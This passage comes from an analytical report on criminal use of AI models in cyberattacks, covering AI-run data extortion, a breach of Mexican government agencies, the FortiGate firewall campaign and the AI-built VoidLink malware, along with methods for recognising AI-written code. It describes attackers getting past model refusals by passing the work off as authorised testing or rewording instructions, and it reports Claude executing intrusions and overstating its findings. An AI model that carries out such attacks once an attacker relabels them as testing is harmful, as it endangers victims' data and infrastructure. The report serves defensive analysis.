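One reason to refuse payment, however persuasive the ransom note, is that promises to delete stolen data are unreliable. When police took down the ransomware group LockBit in 2024, they found that it had kept the data of victims who had paid. The insurer Resilience found that 30 to 40% of its clients who paid to stop a leak did not get what they paid for, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Extortion-Only Attacks Increase, With Data Theft Dominating Ransomware Claims*.

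A detailed note may even help the victim. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) estimates that close to a quarter of victims paid in the CL0P group's first mass data theft, when organisations had little confidence that they could work out what had been stolen. An executive who reads an accurate list of the stolen files no longer has to assume the worst, and may decide that the organisation can tolerate their publication.

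Some data is still worth a great deal to its owner. In the second quarter of 2026, the average payment in Coveware's cases rose to $1.88 million, while the median was $150,000. A few very large payments caused most of the gap, many of them from law firms threatened with the release of sensitive legal records. Silent Ransom, the group that threatened the firms, got in by telephoning staff and visiting offices. Coveware does not mention AI. Reading stolen files probably adds most to a criminal's income when they contain sensitive material like this, and much less when they are ordinary business records.

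### Who directed the work

Anthropic's statements differ on how much humans directed the operation. The August report says that Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take and how to frame the demands. Jacob Klein told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. But in November, to show how much further GTG-1002 had gone, Anthropic wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop directing operations" in the earlier case.

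Claude worked on every stage, from the first scans to the ransom notes, and a human operator supervised it throughout. The operator had given Claude a file of standing instructions on preferred methods and targets, and Claude made many of the choices within those limits. Anthropic did not publish the hours of work and review for this campaign, as it later did for GTG-1002, so nobody can compare the two cases closely.

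Klein said the campaign appeared to be the work of one person outside the United States. Claude did the work that a research team did at Conti, and it also drafted the threats. The August report does not describe any negotiation, so it is unclear who answered any victims who wrote back.

### What Anthropic saw and what it did

Anthropic could see the data Claude analysed and the notes it drafted, but payments would normally go to a Bitcoin wallet and victims' replies to an email account, both outside its systems. Gizmodo reported that it was unclear how many firms paid or how much the hacker made, though it called the scheme the most profitable AI crime to date. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish Bitcoin addresses of the kind outsiders had used to trace payments to Conti.

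Anthropic's investigators found the operation through what the report calls ad hoc threat hunting, meaning staff went looking for suspicious activity. The company's automated checks had not stopped the criminal before the campaign reached at least 17 organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared technical indicators with the authorities and other partners. It also began work on a classifier, a model that screens Claude's use for this type of activity, and added a second detection method. It has not published how well either works.

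Extortionists kept using Claude. In 2026 Anthropic disrupted suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to leak it. Anthropic found that the suspected affiliates often left Claude to work out what was valuable in a victim's systems.

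## The breach of Mexican government agencies: 2,597 reports on 305 servers

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an unknown attacker used two AI models to break into at least nine Mexican government bodies and steal their records. Claude ran most of the commands on the victims' computers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 2,597 reports on 305 servers inside the federal tax authority.

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, discovered the campaign. Its researchers were testing new ways to watch hackers online when they found publicly accessible files, including long conversations between the attacker and Claude, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). The files also held output from a second company's model, whereas Anthropic had seen only what passed through Claude in its own cases.

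Gambit Security published the first account of the breach, *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026), in late February, as it announced $61 million in funding. The account is also a sales pitch, arguing that organisations can no longer count on keeping attackers out and should invest in recovering from attacks, which is Gambit's business. A technical report with most of the detailed figures followed on 10 April. The security company SOCRadar summarised that report in *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026).

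### The stolen records and the agencies' denials

The table combines SOCRadar's list of what Gambit found at each body with the responses that Claims Journal and the trade publication SC Media reported.

| Government body | What the attacker took or reached, according to Gambit | Public response |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records, 52 million directory records | Dismissed the report |
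| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records | No immediate comment |
| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records, 3.6 million property-owner records | No immediate comment |
| State of Jalisco | 50,000 patient records, 17,000 records of domestic violence victims | Denied a breach |
| National electoral institute | 13,800 voter card records | Had identified no breach |
| State of Michoacán | 2.28 million property records, 2,000 user accounts | No immediate comment |
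| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records, 5,000 vendor bid records | No immediate comment |
| State of Tamaulipas | The system that manages staff accounts | No immediate comment |
| Mexico City health department | An email server | Not reported |

Some of the largest numbers are doubtful. Gambit's February post calls the tax records 195 million "identities", but Mexico has about 130 million people, so many of the records must be duplicates or belong to companies, the dead or people abroad. The same post gives the number of civil records as 295, presumably with a word missing. Gambit's figure of tens of millions of electoral institute records is an estimate of how many the attacker could have reached, not how many were taken.

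Sources also disagree on the number of victims. *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, reports at least 10, including a financial institution. *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, from the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, counts 11 government organisations and a water utility. The difference may come from later discoveries, or from counting organisations that the attacker probed but barely entered.

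Three of the nine bodies disputed Gambit's account. The electoral institute said it had not identified any unauthorised access in recent months. Jalisco's government said the attack had affected only federal networks, and SC Media reported that the tax authority also dismissed the breach. The tax authority had issued a denial about a different matter in December 2025, two months before Gambit published anything. Mexico Business News' *SAT Denies Claims of Data Breach* (2025) reported that the authority denied a flaw in its mobile invoicing app after someone offered 120,000 digital tax receipts for sale.

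Other evidence makes a blanket denial hard to believe. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, confirmed that a hacker had misused Claude and banned the accounts. Dragos examined files from the Monterrey intrusion and found a significant compromise there. The electoral institute may have missed a theft of 13,800 records. Jalisco's denial contradicts Gambit's findings, which include malicious software at 20 of the state's agencies. But neither Anthropic nor Dragos confirmed how much data the attacker took from each body, so Gambit is the only source for those totals.

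### Which model did what

Claude Code generated about 75% of the commands run remotely on the government's machines. This is a share of commands, so it cannot be compared with the 80 to 90% of tactical work that Anthropic attributed to Claude in GTG-1002's campaign. The 75% figure also excludes the work the attacker did in November 2025, weeks before the first major activity, to set up a structured project and write prompts.

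Claude also wrote code to exploit 20 software flaws. SC Media said Claude had identified these flaws, but SOCRadar's summary gives them CVE numbers, the labels in a public catalogue of known weaknesses. Some of the agencies were running software that its makers no longer supported. About 40 minutes after its first refusal, Claude ran its first commands on a live government server. The attacker had passed the work off as authorised testing.

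A custom program gathered technical information from servers the attacker had already broken into and sent it to GPT-4.1, which returned structured reports. The model had no direct part in the break-ins.

Claude probably wrote that program. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* says it had 17,550 lines of Python, and Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes a 17,000-line Python program that Claude wrote entirely by itself. If they are the same program, Claude wrote the software that had GPT-4.1 write the reports. Live Science says the attackers then fed those reports back to Claude.

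Early coverage often credited Claude with the reports. Much of the confusion comes from Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, who said that "it produced thousands of detailed reports" without making clear which model he meant. In Claims Journal, the quotation follows a passage about ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. VentureBeat moved it to just after a passage about Claude. The security company CovertSwarm then listed the reports among Claude's tasks.

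The April report attributes the 2,597 reports to GPT-4.1. Gambit had mentioned in its February post that a second AI platform did the data analysis. Dragos found that Claude planned parts of the intrusion, but those plans were separate from the 2,597 reports.

OpenAI's statement is harder to reconcile with Gambit's findings. In February the company said that it had identified the hacker's attempts to break its rules and that its tools had refused to comply, yet GPT-4.1 evidently returned thousands of reports. OpenAI may have meant only the hacker's direct questions to ChatGPT, such as how to move through a network or how likely the victims were to notice, although Gambit says ChatGPT helped with those too. Requests to summarise a server's configuration are also dual-use. System administrators make them every day, and the text may not show that someone has broken into the server.

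### What the reports were for

Each report covered what a server did, which credentials it held and how useful it might be for getting further into the network. According to Simpson, the reports contained plans that named the next internal targets and the credentials to use on them. They thus combined technical findings with recommendations, much as Claude's reports to GTG-1002's operators did.

According to SOCRadar's summary, GPT-4.1 received technical details of the servers. Live Science describes the results as reports on stolen data, which could suggest that the model was reading tax returns. The attacker in Mexico used GPT-4.1 to find out which machines were worth a closer look, at an earlier stage than GTG-2002's operator, who had used Claude to read stolen records.

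CovertSwarm asked where the credentials in the reports came from. Most likely the program took them from the servers, since it collected passwords and access keys along with other details. If so, GPT-4.1 was sorting credentials the attacker already had. CovertSwarm also thought the attacker had got into the networks before using AI, but the April report describes Claude helping with the first break-in at the tax authority.

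At least some of the reports seem to have been meant for a person. Dragos found that GPT-4.1 wrote its structured output in Spanish, the language the attacker used with Claude, although Claude could have used reports in English just as well. According to SOCRadar, the attacker also asked for explanations of unfamiliar systems during the campaign, so a written assessment of each server would have helped the attacker understand it as well as keep records.

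The attacker then built a service that looked up taxpayers in the authority's live systems, and a tool that used the results to forge official tax certificates. Both required knowing which systems held which data. The attacker could have learned this from the reports, but no published account connects a particular report to the forgeries. Gambit believes the attacker wanted government identities, possibly to create fraudulent ones, but does not know what happened to the stolen identities.

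### One person's capacity

The published totals give a rough picture of how the attacker worked.

| Published totals | Average |
|---|---|
| 2,597 reports on 305 servers | 8.5 reports per server |
| 1,088 prompts, 5,317 commands | 4.9 commands per prompt |
| 1,088 prompts in 34 sessions | 32 prompts per session |
| 1,088 prompts in about seven weeks | 22 prompts per day |

The attacker supervised the work closely, typing a new prompt about every five commands on average, whereas GTG-1002's operators let Claude run for hours between approvals. The number of commands per prompt varied widely, because a question might lead to none and a broad instruction to dozens. Still, one person can easily write 22 prompts a day and have most of the day free.

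A human team would not have written all 2,597 reports. It would have picked out the promising servers and given the rest a line each, as i-Soon did with its targets. If an analyst needed half an hour to study a server's details and write each report, the full set would take about 1,300 hours, or 32 working weeks, but that overstates the labour saved because the number of reports mostly reflects how easily a model can write them.

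Reading all 2,597 reports would have taken between 87 and 433 hours at the pace of GTG-1002's operators, who spent two to ten minutes on Claude's findings before approving a break-in. The upper figure comes to more than 60 hours a week for the whole campaign, so the attacker probably sorted the reports and opened only a few, or left much of the reading to Claude.

It is also unclear why there were eight or nine reports per server on average. The program may have requested separate reports on different subjects, or gone over the same machines repeatedly as the attacker learned more. A few large servers could also account for most of the total. The number of servers does not measure what the reports achieved, because the attacker already had access to all 305 when the program collected the data. Gambit's headline figures do not include a better measure, the number of further systems the attacker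 entered because of a report.

They do not include an error rate either. GPT-4.1 summarised data that a program had collected, so it had less opportunity than Claude had in the GTG-1002 campaign to claim a success that never happened. It could still misread the data or misjudge a server's importance. If a report wrongly dismissed a valuable server, the attacker might never have looked at it again.

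Ordinary software can list the programs and accounts on 305 servers. GPT-4.1 added interpretations of those lists, and their value depends on how often they were right. SOCRadar writes that AI let one operator work like a team. That is plausible for the volume of work, but neither SOCRadar nor Gambit's February post compares the attacker with a team of known size doing the same job by hand.

The number of operators is also uncertain. Gambit's February post attributes the breach to "a small group of individuals", and Live Science kept that description after the technical report appeared. SOCRadar's summary of the technical report and SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* both refer to a single operator. Dragos mentions only an unknown adversary.

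It is reasonable to infer from the number of prompts that one person did the work of a team, but this has not been established. The logs identify accounts and sessions, and several people can share an account. Even if one person typed all the prompts, others may have chosen the targets or planned to use the data. Gambit has not linked the breach to a known group, and its researchers do not think a foreign government was involved.

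### The Monterrey water utility

Gambit asked Dragos to help analyze the intrusion at the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, in northern Mexico. Dragos studied more than 350 files, mostly AI-written attack scripts. Its main concern was operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control industrial equipment such as pumps. An attacker who reaches these computers could disrupt the water supply as well as steal data.

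The attacker entered the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the industrial side, recognised what it was and rated it a significant target. It then read the vendor's documentation and made many automated attempts to guess the server's password, all of which failed. Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had reached the control systems.

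When it presented its report, Dragos stressed what the AI did "without being asked". The attacker had not mentioned industrial equipment and showed no real knowledge of it, but had asked for a broad search of the network, and a thorough search would be expected to find such a server. Claude's contribution was to recognize what the server was for. To do so, a newcomer at Conti would have needed a manual that happened to cover this type of equipment, or a colleague who knew it.

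This is also one of the few cases in the campaign where outsiders can compare a model's advice with the result. Claude was right about the server's purpose, but attempts to get in through the login page it considered promising failed. Dragos says Claude identified the industrial link within hours, and that the same work takes considerably longer by hand. Dragos bases that comparison on experience of typical intrusions and did not run a timed test.

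The attacker got into the Monterrey utility's office network, but up-to-date software, good maintenance and careful handling of passwords stopped them from spreading further, according to SOCRadar's summary of Gambit's own technical report. This undermines the sales argument in Gambit's February post that no amount of spending on prevention would have made the attack impossible, though it supports only the narrower claim that prevention can limit the damage once someone is inside.

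Dragos also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that prevention alone is increasingly insufficient, because it sells monitoring for industrial networks. WaterISAC makes a more modest claim in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, written for the water companies that share security information through it. It describes AI-enabled attacks as not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated, but says they already make common weaknesses easier and faster to exploit.

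### Related attacks and an exposed server

Similar intrusions continued after February. In September 2026 Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described two sets of attacks in Latin America. One, which it tracks as CL-CRI-1131, hit a Mexican transport organisation and affected federal ministries in Mexico and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The other, CL-CRI-1163, hit Brazil's financial sector. Both used some of the same infrastructure to relay traffic, but Unit 42 treats them as separate.

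The CL-CRI-1131 attackers ran their own chat page for several AI models and left it open to the internet. According to Unit 42, an unsecured server exposed their "entire playbook, prompt history and staging scripts". Prompt histories can show which decisions people made and which they left to a model, which finished reports rarely do. But in its account, Unit 42 quotes none of the prompts and says little about any reports the models wrote.

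Much of Unit 42's evidence for AI use is indirect. In the Mexican case, the attackers had trouble copying data in April 2026 and worked through a series of numbered scripts, which Unit 42 considered consistent with a model's repeated corrections. The chat page makes this more convincing. In the Brazilian case, they tried nine versions of one tool within two hours, and some of their files had names containing words such as "creative" and "careful". The Brazilian evidence is weaker because human programmers also number their versions and give files odd names.

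It is not clear that the people behind CL-CRI-1131 also carried out the breach Gambit described. The security company CloudSEK investigated the same activity under the name Operation Escaneo after finding an open server in early 2026. Unit 42 later saw the attackers use that server to receive stolen data. CloudSEK attributed the operation with medium confidence to Mexican Mafia, a hacking group that has claimed attacks on Mexican institutions since 2024.

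CloudSEK said the breach in Gambit's report had not been linked to that group. It also said, with high confidence, that the attacker it had studied was "following the same footsteps", which could mean the same people or others who copied their approach. Unit 42 cites Gambit's findings as related activity but does not say who was responsible. The 2,597 reports come from the breach Gambit investigated, and there is no comparable count for CL-CRI-1131.

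The two companies also judged the attackers' competence differently. CloudSEK called them operationally disciplined and pointed to their structured documentation, which included dated settings files for each target with comments by the operators. Unit 42 took the attackers' open server as a sign of a fundamental lack of operational maturity. Both descriptions can be true, because the attackers kept good records but left them exposed, and those records revealed more about the operation than poorer ones would have.

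Gambit, CloudSEK, Unit 42 and, in another case, Amazon's researchers learned much of what they know from material that attackers had left exposed. Public knowledge of AI-written attack documentation therefore comes disproportionately from careless operators. More careful ones may use the same methods but keep their files hidden and check a model's work more thoroughly.

CloudSEK's history of Mexican Mafia also gives some idea of what attackers could do in Mexico before these campaigns. In August 2024 the group broke into Mexico City's judiciary and later published source code and the credentials of 162,439 users. Its leader, who calls himself Pancho Villa, said the break-in took 10 to 15 minutes because the systems were old and unpatched. The timing is his own boast, but outsiders verified the source code leak. CloudSEK does not mention AI in its account of the attack.

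## AI-written plans and code: the FortiGate campaign and VoidLink

In early 2026 Amazon's threat intelligence staff found an open server where a Russian-speaking criminal with limited technical skill had stored attack plans written by AI. In January, Check Point Research had described a similar collection of AI-written files from a far more capable programmer, who used them to build malware called VoidLink. The two cases give some idea of how much a good written plan helps people of different ability.

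### More than 600 firewalls

FortiGate is a widely used make of firewall, which controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that an attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker got in through administrators' login pages and did not exploit any flaw in the product. The owners had left these pages open to the internet, with weak or commonly reused passwords and no second proof of identity required.

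AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, saw no sign that the attacker had used its systems. It learned about the attacker's use of AI from the files on the server.

The figure of 600 is a count of devices. Some belonged to the same organisation, and others apparently to companies that manage firewalls for many customers, so the number of victims is uncertain. AWS says the attacker then took over the central account directories of "multiple" organisations and copied complete sets of credentials, but does not say how many organisations were affected. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which ransomware groups often do first because a victim without backups has more reason to pay. AWS does not report any subsequent ransomware attacks.

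AWS believes that an attack on this scale would once have taken a much larger and more skilled team. Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) attributed the break-ins to a small group or possibly one person, and Amazon's evidence doesn't narrow it further. But simple scripts have long been able to try common passwords on exposed login pages, so the passwords probably contributed more to the 600 break-ins than AI did. AI probably helped more afterwards, when the attacker had to decode and sort hundreds of stolen settings files and decide which networks were worth entering.

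### The documents on the server

The server held plans, notes and code, along with settings files stolen from victims. None of it was encrypted.

The AI-written plans gave step-by-step instructions, ordered the tasks by priority, and estimated success rates and how long the work would take. Some cited academic research on AI agents that carry out attacks. AWS took this as a sign that the attacker follows the research, though a model could have added the references unprompted.

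The attacker used at least two commercial AI services. One wrote most of the tools and plans, and the attacker turned to the other for help moving further into a particular network. In one case the attacker gave a model the full internal layout of a victim's network, along with working credentials, and asked for a plan to reach the systems the attacker could not yet access. The victim's credentials therefore also passed through an AI company's computers.

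AWS did not name the AI services. CyberInsider, drawing on an investigation by the threat-hunting company Hunt.io, identified them as Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek. The attacker's program passed reconnaissance results to the models, which wrote plans, ranked targets and assessed weaknesses during the break-ins. One victim was an industrial gas company in the Asia-Pacific region.

The operational notes, many of them in Russian, recorded what the attacker had tried and how it went. AWS lists operational reporting among the attacker's uses of AI, so a model may have written some of these notes too, though AWS does not say which ones. The notes mostly record failures, which neither the attacker nor a model was likely to invent. This uncertainty would matter more if they boasted of successes, because Claude often overstated its findings for GTG-1002.

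The code included a reconnaissance program written in two programming languages and many smaller scripts, among them one that displayed results on a dashboard. AWS wrote that so many custom tools would normally indicate a well-resourced development team. The reconnaissance program worked in ordinary conditions but failed in unusual ones.

### Accurate plans, failed attacks

AWS judged the commands in the plans to be technically accurate, but the attacker still failed at almost everything beyond the simplest automated attacks. According to the notes, some victims had already patched the software or closed the network port that the attack needed, and in other cases the flaw did not affect the victim's version of the operating system. The final assessment of one victim described its key systems as "well-protected".

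The instructions in these cases would have worked on a different machine. A plan written in advance relies on assumptions about the target, and the attacker could do little when those assumptions were wrong. According to AWS, the attacker could not compile custom attack code, find out why an attempt had failed or improvise another way in. They moved on to easier targets.

So the plans supplied the right commands in a sensible order, but they could not give an attacker the ability to diagnose failures, which experienced intruders learn from seeing many systems malfunction. This ability matters more in longer operations. Suppose each step of a plan has an 80% chance of working as written, and compare an attacker who gives up at the first failure with one who can repair half of the failures.

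| Length of plan | Gives up at the first failure | Repairs half of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 80% | 90% |
| 5 steps | 33% | 59% |
| 10 steps | 11% | 35% |

The percentages are only an illustration, but they fit Amazon's finding that the attacker did well at logging in and badly deeper inside the networks. They also help explain why the campaign worked at all, since a plan that fails nine times in ten still produces victims when the attacker tries it on hundreds of networks.

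Some of the failures may have been due more to good defences than to the attacker's lack of skill, since an expert might also have failed against a network with no usable weakness. The failures to compile and debug code are better evidence for AWS's low rating of the attacker, because they do not depend on how well the victim was protected.

If the success rates in the plans were accurate, the attacker could have used them to decide which networks to skip. Amazon seems to have had both the forecasts and the notes on what happened, but it has not published a comparison, which would be one of the few direct measurements of how well a model plans an attack.

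The attacker asked a model for help when a step failed. But a model that advises from a description has only the information in it, and someone who does not understand a failure may leave out the detail that explains it. An agent that runs the commands, as Claude mostly did for GTG-1002 and in Mexico, receives every error message. The gap between planning and execution may therefore be narrower when the same model does both. Amazon's finding applies most clearly when a person has to carry out a model's plan.

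### VoidLink: a 20-week plan and a one-week build

VoidLink is a set of programs that work together to control infected Linux computers, mainly servers rented from cloud companies. Check Point Research noticed the first samples in December 2025. Its *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026), published on 13 January, credited the work to several developers who were highly skilled in several programming languages. The company had seen no real infections, and it thought the thorough documentation pointed to a commercial product.

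One week later, Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) revised the company's explanation, attributing almost all of the framework to AI, probably under the direction of one person. The developer had left project files, including source code, plans and part of the instructions to the model, in an open folder on a server.

The developer had used TRAE, a programming tool with a built-in AI agent from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The work followed a method called spec-driven development, which many ordinary software companies use. A developer first describes what the software should do, and a model turns the description into a design and a schedule of short stages called sprints. An agent then writes the code one sprint at a time, and each sprint should end with a version that works and passes its tests.

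For VoidLink, the developer gave the model general guidelines, probably notes on the architecture, and a small amount of existing code. The model produced a plan for three fictional development teams, with a list of features and a set of coding rules. Other files covered progress, tests and bugs. The project had as much documentation as a medium-sized company would produce, but as far as Check Point Research could tell, it had only one developer. Conti had given its human coders similarly narrow specifications, while VoidLink's went to an AI agent. Check Point Research suspected that the developer had worded some of the instructions to get past the model's safeguards.

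| Evidence | Time |
|---|---|
| Earliest plan, dated 27 November 2025 | 20 weeks |
| Schedule across the leaked documents | 30 weeks or more |
| From the earliest plan to a working version on 4 December | 1 week |

According to a test file from 4 December, the project had more than 88,000 lines of code, or about 12,500 lines for each day since the earliest plan. Around the same time, someone submitted a compiled copy to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware, which supports the date independently of the developer's own files. Check Point Research began its investigation with this copy.

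In March, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) described VoidLink as work that would normally have taken three teams 30 weeks but was finished in under a week. The 30 weeks came from a schedule that a model had written for imaginary teams, so the comparison doesn't show that the developer worked 30 times faster than usual. Nobody knows how long real teams would have taken. Line count is also a weak measure of work, because models tend to write long code with many comments.

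The one-week development time is also in some doubt. Cisco Talos found VoidLink victims going back to September 2025, two months before the earliest plan. Talos believes the two accounts are compatible because those victims had version 1.0 and the leaked documents describe version 2.0. If that is right, the developer already had a working predecessor and spent the week rewriting and extending it. Check Point Research had also found signs of an older codebase, which it called minimal. Talos put the development time at about two months and thought even that would be hard for a small team without AI. Under either account, AI probably saved a lot of time, but much less than a reduction from 30 weeks to one.

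Talos tracks the group using VoidLink as UAT-9921 and judges with medium confidence that it has been active since at least 2019. The group had access to parts of the source code, but Talos did not see it use AI tools in the break-ins. VoidLink keeps an audit trail of every action, which provides part of the operational record without a language model, and has view-only accounts for people who do not operate it. Talos considers such features crucial where an operation needs legal or corporate oversight, and it could not rule out that some of the activity was an authorised exercise.

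### How to recognise AI-written code

Check Point Research had unusually good evidence of AI authorship for VoidLink. In the saved instructions, a person asked a model for a design and a plan. The code followed the written coding rules so closely that the researchers had little doubt the model had worked from them. When the researchers gave the specifications to a model in TRAE and had it build the framework sprint by sprint, the result resembled VoidLink in structure and content.

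The researchers started the replication from finished documents, so they tested the building stage but not the planning. They did not publish a measure of how similar the two programs were or say how long the replication took. The experiment shows that the documents were detailed enough for a model to follow, but not who could have written them.

Analysts usually have only the program. Working from the malware alone, the security company Sysdig put the probability of AI assistance at 70 to 80% in its *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026), published four days before Check Point Research disclosed the leak. Sysdig did not explain how it calculated the figure. In *VoidLink*, Downing examined one compiled sample for the security company Ontinue. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* drew on a separate leak, which contained the source code of the part that hides the malware.

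The signs these analysts relied on resemble those Amazon found in the FortiGate attacker's tools. Most of them also have an ordinary explanation.

| Sign | Where analysts found it | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that only repeat the name of a function | FortiGate tools | A beginner wrote the code |
| More work on formatting than on function | FortiGate tools | The author wanted to show the tool to others |
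| Stock names such as "John Doe" | VoidLink (Sysdig) | The author copied a template |
| Numbered phases with one missing and one used twice | VoidLink (Downing) | Someone removed or merged a phase |
| Comments that explain basics, as in a tutorial | VoidLink (Elastic) | The author copied teaching material |
| Discarded approaches left in the comments | VoidLink (Elastic) | A programmer kept notes while testing |

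Several such signs together are more convincing than any one of them if they are independent, but they often aren't. A developer who copies from tutorials will leave both stock names and basic explanations, and these don't count as two separate signs because they come from the same habit.

Analysts can also draw different conclusions from the same sign. Downing took the leftover labels and status messages to mean that nobody had supervised the model closely, because professional malware developers remove them. Sysdig's team saw similarly wordy output and concluded that a skilled developer had used AI to save time on routine parts. Downing called his sample a production version, but Check Point Research had listed the same file on 13 January, when it judged that the samples were probably unfinished builds. Developers commonly leave status messages in software they are still testing, so the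 messages are weak evidence of carelessness.

Research on automatic detectors gives another reason for caution. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested three specialised detectors and eight general language models on solutions to 18 programming problems. Each problem had one human solution and one from each of seven AI systems. Two of the specialised detectors labelled almost every program as AI-written, so they were right about nearly all of the AI code and wrong about nearly all of the human code. Both scored 50%, the same as guessing would give.

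The best general model, GPT-5-mini, was right 76 to 96% of the time, depending on which system had written the code. When Djire told it to look first at features such as comments and names, which analysts also use, its accuracy fell to between 43 and 77%. The same instruction improved Claude Sonnet 5's results. The test included only 18 programs written by people, and the AI code came from older systems. The programs were also short exercises, so an analyst with 88,000 lines to read may do better.

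*The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Its software identified with nearly 90% accuracy which of 20 models had written a piece of code, compared with 5% for guessing. But every candidate was a known model, and an investigator also has to consider people, unknown models and code that a person and a model wrote together.

*From Tokens to Files* (2026) reports that detectors wrongly flagged human code as AI-written about ten times as often in the worst programming language as they did overall, and warns that a single threshold is unfair to authors who use less common languages. VoidLink's main program is in Zig, a language few malware authors use. The same study found that detectors gave far more false alarms for single lines and blocks than for whole files. The examples in security reports are mostly single comments, labels and headings. Human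 analysts may not make the same mistakes as software, but nobody seems to have measured how often they are wrong.

Even a good sign of AI authorship cannot show whether AI wrote a piece of malware without some idea of how common AI-written malware is. Suppose a sign appears in 80% of AI-written malware and 20% of human-written malware. A program with that sign has an 80% chance of being AI-written if half of all new malware is, but only about a 31% chance if a tenth is. There is no reliable figure for the real share.

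In its March digest, Check Point Research advised defenders to assume by default that AI helped to write new malware, even when they see no sign of it. This makes little difference to defenders, who have to remove the malware whoever wrote it. But the assumption is not a finding, so surveys of AI-made malware should leave out cases that rest on it. VoidLink belongs in such surveys because of the saved instructions and the matching coding rules. The judgement about the FortiGate tools rests on the style of the code and on plans and other files that show heavy use of AI.

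### Who gains most from AI-written documents

Many security companies argue that AI helps the least skilled attackers most. CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* quotes C.J. Moses, a security chief at Amazon, as saying that commercial AI lets even unsophisticated attackers work at scale. Downing thinks VoidLink shows that the skill barrier has fallen. Elastic's researchers argue that someone who understands the ideas behind such malware but can't program it from scratch can now produce a working version by going back and forth with a model.

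The FortiGate campaign supports part of this. An attacker of low to medium ability ran a large collection of custom tools and got deep into several organisations. Talos had thought Conti's manuals were good enough for a newcomer but never tested this. The FortiGate campaign comes close to a test, because the attacker had accurate instructions but little skill. They succeeded against poorly protected networks and failed against most others. AI seems to have helped the attacker use many more tools and reach many more victims, without adding much technical skill.

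VoidLink is evidence for the opposite view, that AI adds most to people who already know a lot. Check Point Research considers it the first documented case of truly advanced AI-written malware, and credits the developer's security knowledge and disciplined method for the result. Most users of criminal forums, it says, ask a model for malware as if typing into a search engine and get unsophisticated results. The documents helped VoidLink's developer because they described the right product in enough detail to test it. That takes someone who knows what to ask for, notices when a test passes for the wrong reason and corrects the specification before the next sprint.

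But much of the evidence for the VoidLink developer's skill comes from code that a model mostly wrote. On 13 January, Check Point Research inferred high expertise from the code's quality, but it later learned that AI had written nearly all of the code, which makes that inference much weaker. Sysdig counted precise technical comments in Chinese and a deep knowledge of Linux as signs of a human expert, although a language model can supply both.

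Elastic's material is better evidence because it shows what the developer did. One folder held ten successive versions of the same component, and Elastic also found copies compiled for particular versions of Linux. This suggests that someone had tried them on real machines and reported back what went wrong. The developer had also replaced one method after it proved unstable. Elastic's researchers concluded that a person and a model had worked together. The FortiGate attacker could not diagnose failures in this way.

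Neither case shows who gains most from AI, because nobody knows what either person would have achieved without it. They also did different jobs. The FortiGate attacker had to work in other people's networks, which the owners may have changed since the plan was written, while VoidLink's developer could rerun a failed test as often as necessary. A proper comparison would give novices and experts the same task, with and without AI, and measure the difference. It would also need to define what counts as a gain, because someone who goes from no working tool to a crude one has improved greatly in relative terms, but a developer who saves two months on an advanced framework may do more damage.

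Less skilled operators probably gain most on tasks where the same steps work on many targets and a failure has no consequences for them. When a project depends on finding out why something failed, a written plan is likely to be more useful to people who already have some skill, at least while a person has to diagnose the failure.

### What the files gave away

Amazon and Check Point Research both relied on their subjects' carelessness, as Gambit did with the attacker in Mexico. Because the subjects used AI, their carelessness exposed more. A lone programmer would be unlikely to write progress reports for three nonexistent teams, but a model readily produces them, often with dates. TRAE also automatically saved key parts of the developer's instructions in helper files, which apparently went onto the server with the source code, perhaps without the developer's knowledge.

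These files could easily have misled the investigators. Read at face value, VoidLink's schedules describe a well-funded organisation with more than 30 weeks of work ahead of it, which fitted Check Point Research's mistaken first impression that several expert teams were building the malware. The researchers became suspicious because they had been collecting samples since December and had seen the program grow much faster than scheduled.

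A plan is evidence of what someone intended or what a model proposed, but investigators need other evidence to establish what happened. For VoidLink, they had dated samples and the copy on VirusTotal. In the FortiGate case, they had the attacker's notes, which showed that many of the planned attacks had failed. An investigator who found only the plans, which included accurate commands and expected success rates, would have thought the attacker was much more dangerous.

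## Status reports and staff paperwork for influence and scam operations

Conti's middle managers kept demanding reports, but few of those reports survive in the leaked chats. OpenAI and Anthropic have since read many such documents, because people who ran propaganda campaigns and scams had ChatGPT or Claude write or edit them for superiors, clients and employees. Unlike an agent's records of its own intrusions, these documents mostly described work that people had done.

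### A refused plan and a status report

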